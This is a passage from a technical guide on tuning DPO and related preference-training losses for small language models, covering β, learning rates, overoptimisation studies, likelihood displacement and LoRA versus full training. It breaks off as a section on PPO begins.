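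The first rule, dividing the learning rate by the number of blocks $k$, follows if each block lowers the loss by a similar amount per update, so that $k$ blocks make $k$ times the progress. Without a master copy, a higher learning rate also means that fewer updates are lost to rounding. Progress then grows with the square of the rate, so the rate is divided by $\sqrt{k}$ instead. If the last block of a 32-block model trains best at $3.2\times10^{-5}$, the full model should use about $1\times10^{-6}$ with a master copy and $5.7\times10^{-6}$ without one.

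TipSweep avoids borrowing a learning rate from a model of another size, but Chen and colleagues define the best rate as the one with the lowest training loss, which may not produce the best answers in DPO. A developer could use TipSweep to find a plausible range for a small model, then choose a rate within it by comparing how models trained at different rates score on chat benchmarks.

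## Limiting drift from the starting model: β, training length and choice of loss

After choosing a learning rate, a developer can limit how far the model drifts from its reference model through β, the length of training and the choice of loss. Copying these choices from a larger model is risky if small models drift further under the same settings, as one set of experiments suggests.

### What β does during a DPO run

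For one preference pair, let the margin $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's log-probability ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, minus the rejected answer's. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer. This probability reaches 90% when $\beta\Delta = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which requires a margin of $2.2/\beta$, or 4.4 at β = 0.5, 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01.

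Two answers of UltraFeedback's average length have about 610 tokens in total. If a margin of 22 is spread evenly over them, each token in the chosen answer becomes about 4% more likely and each token in the rejected answer about 4% less likely. For a margin of 220, the changes are 43% and 30%, which would alter the model's writing far more.

β also appears twice in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\;\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

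With Adam, the first β multiplies both the gradient and the typical gradient size that divides it, so it cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. With plain stochastic gradient descent, this factor would make each update ten times smaller if β were cut tenfold.

The remaining factor, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is the weight each pair carries in the update. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. When a pair's margin $\Delta$ reaches 22, its weight falls to 0.10 with β = 0.1 but to 0.45 with β = 0.01. A high β therefore shifts training towards pairs the model hasn't yet learned, while a low β keeps the weights of all pairs similar.

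A developer can log the margins during training and compare them with $2.2/\beta$. If nearly all the margins stay far below that value, β is barely restraining training, and lowering it further will change little. In the Qwen3 grid, Mahadik and colleagues usually got the best results at 0.01, the lowest β they tried, so the margins there were probably large enough for higher β values to make a difference.

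### Why β values from different losses don't compare

IPO and SLiC are alternatives to DPO that use the same margin. IPO replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error, and SLiC replaces it with a straight line that stops at zero. Even within IPO, the meaning of β varies between papers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the loss whose target margin is half that of the version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The table shows what β = 0.1 requires in each case.

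| Loss | Formula for one pair | Margin at β = 0.1 | Beyond that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | 22 for 90% | The push keeps weakening |
| IPO, Viano and colleagues' form | $(\Delta - 1/(2\beta))^2$ | 5 | The loss pulls the margin back |
| IPO, Rafailov and colleagues' form | $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$ | 10 | The loss pulls the margin back |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\beta\Delta)$ | 10 | The push stops |

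SmolTulu's β of 5 is for a length-normalised loss. For 200-token answers, it is equivalent to a β of $5/200 = 0.025$ on summed log probabilities, and a pair reaches 90% at a summed margin of 88. Using β = 5 in ordinary DPO would lower that margin to 0.44, so the loss would level off almost immediately. Copying β = 0.1 from ordinary DPO into the length-normalised loss would raise the required margin to 4,400 and remove nearly all restraint on drift.

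When the two answers differ in length, each has its own multiplier, which is β divided by the answer's length in tokens. With β = 5, the multiplier is 0.05 for a chosen answer of 100 tokens and 0.0125 for a rejected answer of 400 tokens. Ordinary DPO can't reproduce this with any single β, because it applies the same β to both answers.

### Overoptimisation at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC. They tried seven β values for each combination of model and loss, for 63 runs in all. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

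Each β leads to a different final KL divergence, which the team calls a KL budget. For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the budget and then fell. The win rate also rose and then fell during training. Runs with a small β did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence continued to grow. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 updates, only 30 more than the warm-up. The team evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could be earlier.

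At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models, and it started to overoptimise almost immediately with every loss. Both larger models had much better win rates. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none.

IPO also generally kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same β. This is partly because of the formulas. At β = 0.1, IPO aims for a margin of 10, where the weight on DPO's gradient is still more than half its initial value.

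Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a curve from earlier work on separate reward models, where, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, true reward also rises and then falls with KL divergence. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad \text{with its peak at } d^* = e^{a/b-1}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results support a peak more than they support this exact shape.

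One cause is that the preference pairs leave most of the model's behaviour unspecified. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable. A policy that gives A and B 50% each achieves this, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to C, which no judge has seen, and splits the rest equally between A and B.

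Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so these training statistics could not be used to detect the decline. An answer's length alone predicted the change in its log probability much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features such as length. Adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent overoptimisation.

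These experiments are the clearest evidence that small models need tighter limits on drift, but they don't fit well with the Qwen3 results. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model drifted too far at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, while the small Qwen3 models did best at rates around ten times higher. Pythia dates from 2023, so the base model's quality may matter more than its size. The tasks also differ, and a model may have less to learn from a narrow summarisation dataset before it begins to exploit length. Rafailov and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every size, so they couldn't show whether a better rate would have protected the small model.

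### Tests on newer small models

The same team repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B, on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO and SLiC again produced a peak followed by a decline, so the problem isn't specific to Pythia or to summaries. But testing a single model size can't show whether the problem is worse in smaller models.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, trained for longer, making five passes over about 73,500 pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback, with β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. Two judge models compared each trained model with its SFT version, and the paper reports length-corrected win rates. A win rate below 50% therefore means preference training made the model worse.

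At the lowest β, 0.01, one pass was clearly better than five for both models. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 won 71.8% of comparisons after one pass but only 53.2% after five, and Llama 3.2 1B dropped from about 45% to 12%. With β = 0.05, Llama finished at 51%.

The decline is weaker evidence about the effect of size than it seems, because the learning rates were very different. Najafi and Fyshe used $5\times10^{-4}$ for DPO on SmolLM2 135M and Llama 1B, $5\times10^{-5}$ on SmolLM2 360M and $1\times10^{-5}$ on Llama 3 8B. The highest is more than 60 times the highest rate in the Qwen3 grid, although both Llama models used LoRA, which changes the scale of useful rates. Najafi and Fyshe chose their settings by how often the policy ranked held-out pairs correctly, the measure that Rafailov and colleagues found unrelated to the win rate.

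### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The chosen answer's probability often falls during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can do harm. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be worse than either answer in the pair.

The team reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-word answers. They first fine-tuned each model to give the chosen word, then ran DPO on one pair. The table gives the chosen word's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

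| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The cause is in the model's output layer, which gives each token a raw score by comparing the model's internal state with a vector for that token. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two words are similar, their vectors share a large part, which the subtraction cancels. The remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen word and may raise an unrelated word's score more.

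For example, suppose that "No" has a probability of 0.85, "Yes" 0.10 and "Never" 0.05, and that a small update raises their raw scores by 1, 3 and 0 units. Each word's log probability changes by its own rise minus the average rise, weighted by probability:

$$0.85\times1 + 0.10\times3 + 0.05\times0 = 1.15$$

"No" falls by 0.15, "Never" falls by 1.15 and "Yes" rises by 1.85. The loss falls because the margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, but the only response that has risen is "Yes".

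For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. Let $h^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer and $h^-$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = h^+\!\cdot h^- - \lVert h^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers in a pair more similarly. The team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, and the groups differed in score. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop in probability.

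In a more realistic test, the team asked two chat models to answer unsafe requests, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO on pairs of each model's own answers. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so training had mostly pushed the models from one refusal towards another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Including an SFT term on the chosen answer in the loss also prevented the drop, but helped less.

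Neither experiment suggests that displacement gets worse as models shrink. When models were trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell least in the 2-billion-parameter model and most in the 8-billion-parameter model. Refusals also fell more in the 8-billion-parameter model. The models come from different families, so these results don't show that larger models are more vulnerable either. Similarity between the preferred and rejected answers is a better-supported explanation for displacement than model size, and developers can measure it before training.

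A fall in the chosen answer's probability also doesn't reliably indicate damage. In the Pythia experiments, win rates improved at first as the chosen answers lost probability, and declined only later. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly harmless in general instruction-following. It matters most when the opposite of the chosen behaviour is dangerous, as with refusals.

### Whether the best loss depends on size

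Several other losses change what the model learns from. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes three common ones:

- SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log probability per token of the two answers.
- ORPO combines SFT on the chosen answer with a preference term in a single stage, also without a reference model.
- KTO uses single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

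Najafi and Fyshe compared DPO and SimPO with their own loss, MMPO, tuning the settings separately at each size. These are the best win rates over the SFT version at any checkpoint:

| Model | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 16.3% | 68.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 63.4% |

SimPO peaked at about 37% on the smallest model and 41% on the next. MMPO seems to be the safest choice for small models, and its results barely changed with β. But the algebra gives a simpler explanation. Their published code gives the chosen and rejected answers scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, and maximises the sum of two terms:

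$$\log\!\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big) + \log\sigma(s_w - s_l) = s_w$$

The second term equals $s_w - \log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, so the logarithms cancel. The score $s_w$ is the chosen answer's log probability plus a constant from the reference model. MMPO in this form is therefore SFT on the chosen answers, and neither β nor the rejected answers affect the gradient.

Read this way, the table compares DPO with plain imitation. Imitation worked at every size. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match a preference stage, since many of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback come from models far stronger than SmolLM2. DPO may have failed at 135 million parameters because its learning rate was very high. At 360 million, with a rate ten times lower, DPO did better than imitation.

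Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, asked directly whether the ranking of losses changes with size. Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K maths problems, using correct worked answers for SFT and pairs of the model's own answers for the preference losses. The figures are the percentage of test problems solved:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
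| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes this reversal to scale, and recommends SFT for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and SimPO for models of 7 billion or more.

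Much of the reversal comes from formatting, because the scores count only answers in the exact format that the test expects. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% with more lenient scoring. At 7 billion parameters, lenient scoring lowers SimPO by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raises SFT by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6.

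SimPO's settings are also a problem. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin γ of 0.5. Because SimPO's loss divides log probabilities by length, the chosen answer's average log probability per token would have to exceed the rejected one's by $0.5/0.1 = 5$ to reach that margin. Chosen tokens would then be, on average, about 150 times as likely as rejected ones. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart with hardly any weakening during training, and SimPO has no reference model to limit drift. Najafi and Fyshe tuned γ for each model but tried no β above 0.5. Neither study shows how SimPO performs on a small model with a β suited to its length-normalised loss.

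The two studies also disagree about larger models, since Najafi and Fyshe found DPO better than SimPO at 8 billion parameters. Li used one learning rate, $1\times10^{-6}$, for every method and size, so a change in the best learning rate across sizes could be mistaken for a change in the best loss. On a harder maths test, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 points of one another, and SimPO came second.

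Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 preference losses, running each loss five times. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO but did not reach the corrected threshold, so the test could have missed gains that a developer would care about. IPO scored 2.6 points higher than DPO in this comparison and drifted less in the Pythia runs, so it is a reasonable second loss to try.

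When the data include ratings, another option is the RDPO loss from Viano and colleagues. It raises the margin required between two answers in proportion to the gap in their ratings, so an answer rated 5 needs a larger margin over one rated 1 than over one rated 4. RDPO had the best average win rate on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned how strongly the ratings affect the loss on one of these models and reused that setting on the other two, so their results don't show whether it would carry over to a much smaller model.

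### What to try first

The evidence doesn't support a single β for small models. The Pythia results favour a high value and the Qwen3 results a low one, so the first test should include both 0.1 and 0.01.

| Choice | Try first | Signs that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 and 0.01, with ordinary DPO | Too low: KL divergence and answer length keep rising while the win rate falls. Too high: most margins pass 2.2/β early and the win rate levels off, but a lower β improves it |
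| Passes | One, saving a checkpoint at least every tenth of the way | Too many: an early checkpoint beats the last. Too few: the win rate is still rising at the end |
| Loss | DPO, with SFT on the chosen answers as a baseline | SFT does as well, or the chosen answers lose probability while the behaviour they were meant to teach becomes rarer |

If chosen answers lose probability and the behaviour suffers, the developer should remove pairs with nearly identical answers before changing the loss. An early peak in the win rate is harder to interpret, because a high learning rate can cause it as easily as a low β. Repeating the run at half the learning rate helps to identify the cause. If the win rate then peaks later and higher, the original learning rate was too high. If it peaks later but no higher, the learning rate only changed how quickly the model reached the peak, and the developer should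 next test a higher β or different data.

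## Updating all weights or using LoRA

Developers often use LoRA for models with 8 billion parameters because full training doesn't fit on one graphics card. Full training of a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters often does fit, so the smaller model may not need LoRA even if the recipe copied from a larger model uses it.

### How LoRA works

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the scaled product of two thin matrices to it:

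$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is $n$ by $n$, then $B$ is $n$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $n$, where $r$ is the rank. Together, $B$ and $A$ form an adapter. When $n$ is 2,048 and $r$ is 16, $W$ has 4.2 million weights and the adapter has 65,536, or 1.6% as many.

Training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA = 0$ and the model at first behaves exactly like the original. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, and early in training each term contributes about the same change on average. Dividing the product by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the same learning rate can work for very different ranks. In the experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of 2 between ranks 4 and 512.

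The frozen weights can also serve as the DPO reference model. The training program computes the policy's log probabilities with the adapter switched on and the reference model's with it switched off, so it needs only one copy of the model. The frozen weights must be those of the SFT model, so a developer who also used LoRA for SFT should merge that adapter into the weights before starting DPO. Otherwise, switching off all adapters brings back the pretrained model, and DPO measures the policy's drift from that model instead of from the SFT model.

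Full training doesn't have to hold a second copy of the model in memory either. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on removing annotators' biases from preference training, computed the reference model's log probabilities once and stored them. DPO needs only two of these per preference pair.

### What LoRA saves at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters

Full training with Adam in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. LoRA takes 2 bytes for each frozen weight and 16 for each adapter weight. The LoRA totals below assume rank 32 on all the matrices in every block.

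| Held in memory | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights (2 bytes each) | 3.4 GB | 16 GB |
| 16-bit gradients (2 bytes) | 3.4 GB | 16 GB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights (4 bytes) | 6.8 GB | 32 GB |
| Adam's two running averages (8 bytes) | 13.6 GB | 64 GB |
| **Total for full training** | **27 GB** | **128 GB** |
| **Total for LoRA** | **4 GB** | **17 GB** |

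LoRA cuts total memory about sevenfold at both sizes. At 8 billion parameters, this reduces the hardware needed from at least two 80 GB cards to one 24 GB card. At 1.7 billion, full training already fits on a single 40 GB card, with room for activations, the intermediate values that training stores for each batch. LoRA still matters to someone with a 16 or 24 GB card, since full training on a 24 GB card is realistic only up to about 1 billion parameters.

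Activations also take up a larger share of memory in a small model, and LoRA does little to reduce them. Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so the raw next-token scores for one sequence of 1,280 tokens take 0.8 GB at 32 bits each, whatever the model's size. In *BA-DPO*, full training of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model peaked at 11 to 19 GB, though the 16-byte rule gives 8 GB. LoRA training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at 21.5 GB, about 4 GB above the table's figure. Both runs computed the scores in pieces to save memory.

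*BA-DPO* updated all weights at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and kept them in 32-bit precision to avoid losing small updates to 16-bit rounding. With LoRA, keeping the adapters in 32-bit precision takes very little extra memory.

LoRA also saves some computation. For each token, full training of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix takes about $3n^2$ multiplications: $n^2$ to compute the output, $n^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and $n^2$ for the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the last step but adds about $6nr$ multiplications for its own matrices. As a share of full training, its cost is

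$$\frac{2n^2+6nr}{3n^2} = \frac{2}{3}+\frac{2r}{n}$$

At rank 32, LoRA needs about 70% of the compute of updating all weights in a model of width 2,048, and 68% in one of width 4,096. At rank 256, these shares rise to 92% and 79%, so a high rank removes most of the compute saving in a narrow model.

### A comparison at 124 million parameters

In their Stanford course project, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang compared LoRA with updating all weights on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The model had to decide whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. After three passes over 283,011 examples, updating all weights reached 89.2% accuracy. LoRA reached 85.7% at rank 4, 86.3% at rank 8 and 85.2% at rank 16.

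The gap narrowed with more training. The best SFT results were 89.87% for full training and 87.70% for LoRA at rank 8. DPO then added 0.18 points to full training and 0.78 to LoRA. LoRA did not reduce training time. Feng and Yang explain that their H100 card was limited by computation, not memory, so using less memory did not help. The formula above would still predict a time saving on such a card. Perhaps the adapters' many small multiplications used the card inefficiently.

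The comparison is weak evidence against LoRA because Feng and Yang did not run a separate learning-rate search for it. They used $5\times10^{-5}$ for full training and $2\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA at every rank. They tuned the DPO learning rate and β only on the fully trained model, then kept those values for later runs. Because they also ran each configuration only once, a difference of 0.18 points could be due to chance.

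The DPO result says even less about open-ended answers. The chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer the incorrect one, and the loss printed in the paper has no reference term. Let $z$ be the log probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. With only two labels, the correct one has probability $\sigma(z)$, and the losses are

$$\text{SFT: } -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \text{DPO as printed: } -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

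At β = 1 they are identical. Feng and Yang used 0.2, which makes the loss level off later but trains the model toward the same thing. If their code matches the formula, the DPO stage was additional SFT with a different learning rate and a slightly altered loss. That would also explain why DPO without an SFT stage came within half a point of SFT.

### How a learning-rate search changes the result

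Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared the two methods more carefully on a similar task, labelling prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained an encoder, which reads a whole prompt and outputs a label, and a decoder, which generates text, each with 400 million parameters. They first used conventional learning rates of $2\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2\times10^{-5}$ for full training. Over 15 random seeds, the encoder scored 84.6% with full training and 82.6% with LoRA.

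The team then tried six learning rates per method on the encoder, with five seeds each, and chose the best on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate. In a fresh comparison at those rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full training 84.1%, a difference well within the 2-point margin the team had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. LoRA was much more sensitive to a badly chosen rate. At five times the original rate, its validation score fell to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full training.

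Both studies used a LoRA learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, but Alderete and colleagues multiplied $BA$ by 16, while Feng and Yang multiplied it by 2 at rank 8. The same rate therefore changed Alderete and colleagues' model about eight times as fast at the start of training. A rate that was too high in their study could have been too low in Feng and Yang's, so anyone copying a LoRA learning rate also needs to copy the multiplier.

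Results from classification may not carry over to written answers either. When the decoder produced only a verdict, full training beat LoRA by 2.7 points. When Alderete and colleagues trained it to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 82.7% and 82.6%, even at the original rates. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help LoRA, so the content of the reason seems to matter.

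### When LoRA has enough capacity

Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate separately for every condition, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. In SFT on instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full training. Lower ranks did too at first, then fell behind after a number of updates that depended on the rank, as if the adapter had run out of capacity. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full training on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

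Where the adapters go matters more than their size. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, which hold most of a model's weights, even with about 250 million parameters in each case. Some preference-training recipes still adapt only attention, including those in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) and *Geometry of Values* (2026), the latter for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. A poor result from such a recipe may be due to where the adapters were placed.

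A rough calculation shows which training stages might exceed an adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that training text carries around 1 bit per token. At rank 32, an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has about 35 million parameters, so it could store about 70 million bits. An SFT set of 60,000 answers of 305 tokens each contains at most 18 million bits, while one with 2 million answers of that length would contain about 600 million. The SFT figures overstate what a model must store to learn a general skill, but they suggest that LoRA is riskier in a large SFT stage than in a modest one.

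Reinforcement learning needs less capacity because each answer receives only a single score. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full training on maths problems even at rank 1. Each DPO label also carries at most one bit. But when other models wrote the pairs, the small model may learn something new from the text itself, so the argument that DPO needs little capacity is strongest for pairs sampled from the small model itself.

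The experiments did not include DPO, and the SFT comparisons measured loss rather than answer quality. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested programming and maths, where LoRA was less able to match full training. Alderete and colleagues recount that LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full training on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and that rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction data.

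LoRA can also perform worse than updating all weights when batches are large. On a 10,000-example dataset, Thinking Machines Lab found that the gap grew with batch size and that raising the rank didn't help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training.

### LoRA's learning rate

In the same experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about 10 times the best rate for full training. For runs shorter than about 100 updates, preliminary evidence suggested a factor of 15. LoRA starts slowly because changes to $A$ have almost no effect while $B$ is close to zero, so short runs need a higher rate.

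Thinking Machines Lab's *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives a formula for the SFT rate in terms of the model's width $n$:

$$\eta = 5\times10^{-5}\times M\times\left(\frac{2000}{n}\right)^{P}$$

$M$ is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full training. $P$ is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. The formula gives these LoRA rates:

| Model | Width | LoRA rate for SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ |
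| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | $4.6\times10^{-4}$ |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | $4.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ |

A developer moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 1-billion-parameter one would therefore raise the learning rate by a factor of 1.7, while one moving between Qwen3 sizes would barely change it. The formula comes from SFT, and the Qwen3 results for full training suggest that DPO learning rates depend much more on model size.

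Theory predicts that the ratio between the two methods' rates should itself change with width. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, apply the reasoning behind μP to LoRA. As in full training, each update's changes to $A$ add up over $n$ inputs, so each of the adapter's $r$ internal values shifts by about $\eta n$. $B$, whose entries are now about $\eta$, passes those shifts on to the output:

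$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\times r\times\eta\times\eta n = \alpha\,\eta^2 n$$

To keep this constant, LoRA's learning rate must scale as $1/\sqrt{n}$. μP's rule for full training is $1/n$, so the ratio of LoRA's rate to the full-training rate should grow as $\sqrt{n}$. If the right ratio were 10 at a width of 4,096, it would be about 7 at 2,048. Thinking Machines Lab found no such change in its sweep of 14 models, but a difference this small would be easy to miss.

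An earlier version of Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommended a LoRA learning rate 20 to 100 times the rate for full training, depending on model size, but a 2026 version recommends about 10 times. A developer who uses the older figure could start with a rate several times too high.

### Preference training below 4 billion parameters

The most direct DPO comparison at this size is a calibration test in *BA-DPO*, on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The training labels came from simulated annotators who tended to favour answers signed with certain first names. The probability that the model gives those names shows how much of the preference it absorbed. All runs used β = 0.1 and 1,000 updates of 32 pairs each, and the LoRA runs used rank 32 on all linear layers. Higher judge scores are better.

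| Training | Learning rate | Probability of a favoured name | Judge score | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 50% | −3.30 | – |
| Full | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 96% | −2.75 | 0.037 |
| LoRA | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 95% | −2.71 | 0.038 |
| LoRA | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 99.6% | −2.46 | 0.032 |

At ten times the learning rate, LoRA closely reproduced full training, and this small model drifted about as far from the reference model. *BA-DPO* advises against raising the rate more than tenfold, because its bias-removal method worked less well at $2\times10^{-5}$. For ordinary DPO, though, that rate gave the best judge score and the lowest KL divergence.

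The test used one seed and one learning rate for full training, so it doesn't show which method is better when each has its best settings. Mahadik and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 models did best with full-training learning rates of $4\times10^{-6}$ and above, which would put LoRA's best rate around $4\times10^{-5}$ or higher. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* used a validation search to choose a learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$ for DPO and IPO, with attention-only adapters on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

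Results from related training methods also give little sign that LoRA handicaps small models. *AdaMame* (2026) compared LoRA with full training in SFT of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for multilingual maths, using a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA. LoRA scored 60.6% and full training 59.2%. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) combined distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B. The model's average reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 across LoRA ranks from 8 to 128.

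*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports less favourable results for LoRA. It trained policies on scores from AI judges, using three reward set-ups. Full training reached average scores of 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330, while LoRA at rank 32 scored 0.295 with all three. The paper suggests that the adapter's capacity was the limit. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that rank 1 is enough for maths, and a LoRA learning rate that was too low could produce the same pattern.

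No published test has compared LoRA with updating all weights in DPO at both small and large model sizes, with a separate learning-rate search for each, so it is unknown whether LoRA reduces quality more in small models than in large ones.

### Choosing a method and comparing fairly

Memory is the best basis for choosing between full training and LoRA. A developer can estimate the memory full training needs by multiplying the number of parameters by 16 bytes and adding several gigabytes for activations, plus 2 bytes per parameter if the reference model stays in memory. If that fits on the available hardware, full training is simpler, because there is no rank, multiplier or adapter placement to set, and the published DPO sweeps across model sizes apply directly. If it doesn't fit, a reasonable start is LoRA at rank 32 on all linear layers, with ten times the learning rate used for full training.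 LoRA also suits developers who want many versions of one model, since they can store a small adapter for each and serve them all from one copy of the base model.

A fair comparison starts both methods from the same SFT model and uses the same preference pairs, number of updates and moderate batch size. Each method should be tested at the same number of learning rates, centred on its own likely best value. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a batch size of 128, full training could use $2\times10^{-6}$, $4\times10^{-6}$, $8\times10^{-6}$ and $16\times10^{-6}$, and LoRA ten times each of those. If the best rate falls at the edge of either range, the developer should extend that range before comparing the methods. The developer should choose each method's rate on one set of prompts, then repeat the two winning configurations with at least three seeds and compare them on fresh prompts.

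## Training a small model against a reward model

PPO uses a reward model to train the policy, so the developer has to choose a size for each. The policy has to be small enough to run on a laptop or a single graphics card, but the reward model can be larger because it is needed only during training. In experiments, shrinking the reward model has had quite different effects from shrinking the policy.

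### One PPO step

A PPO run repeats the same cycle:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the training program records the probability of each token in them.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a score.
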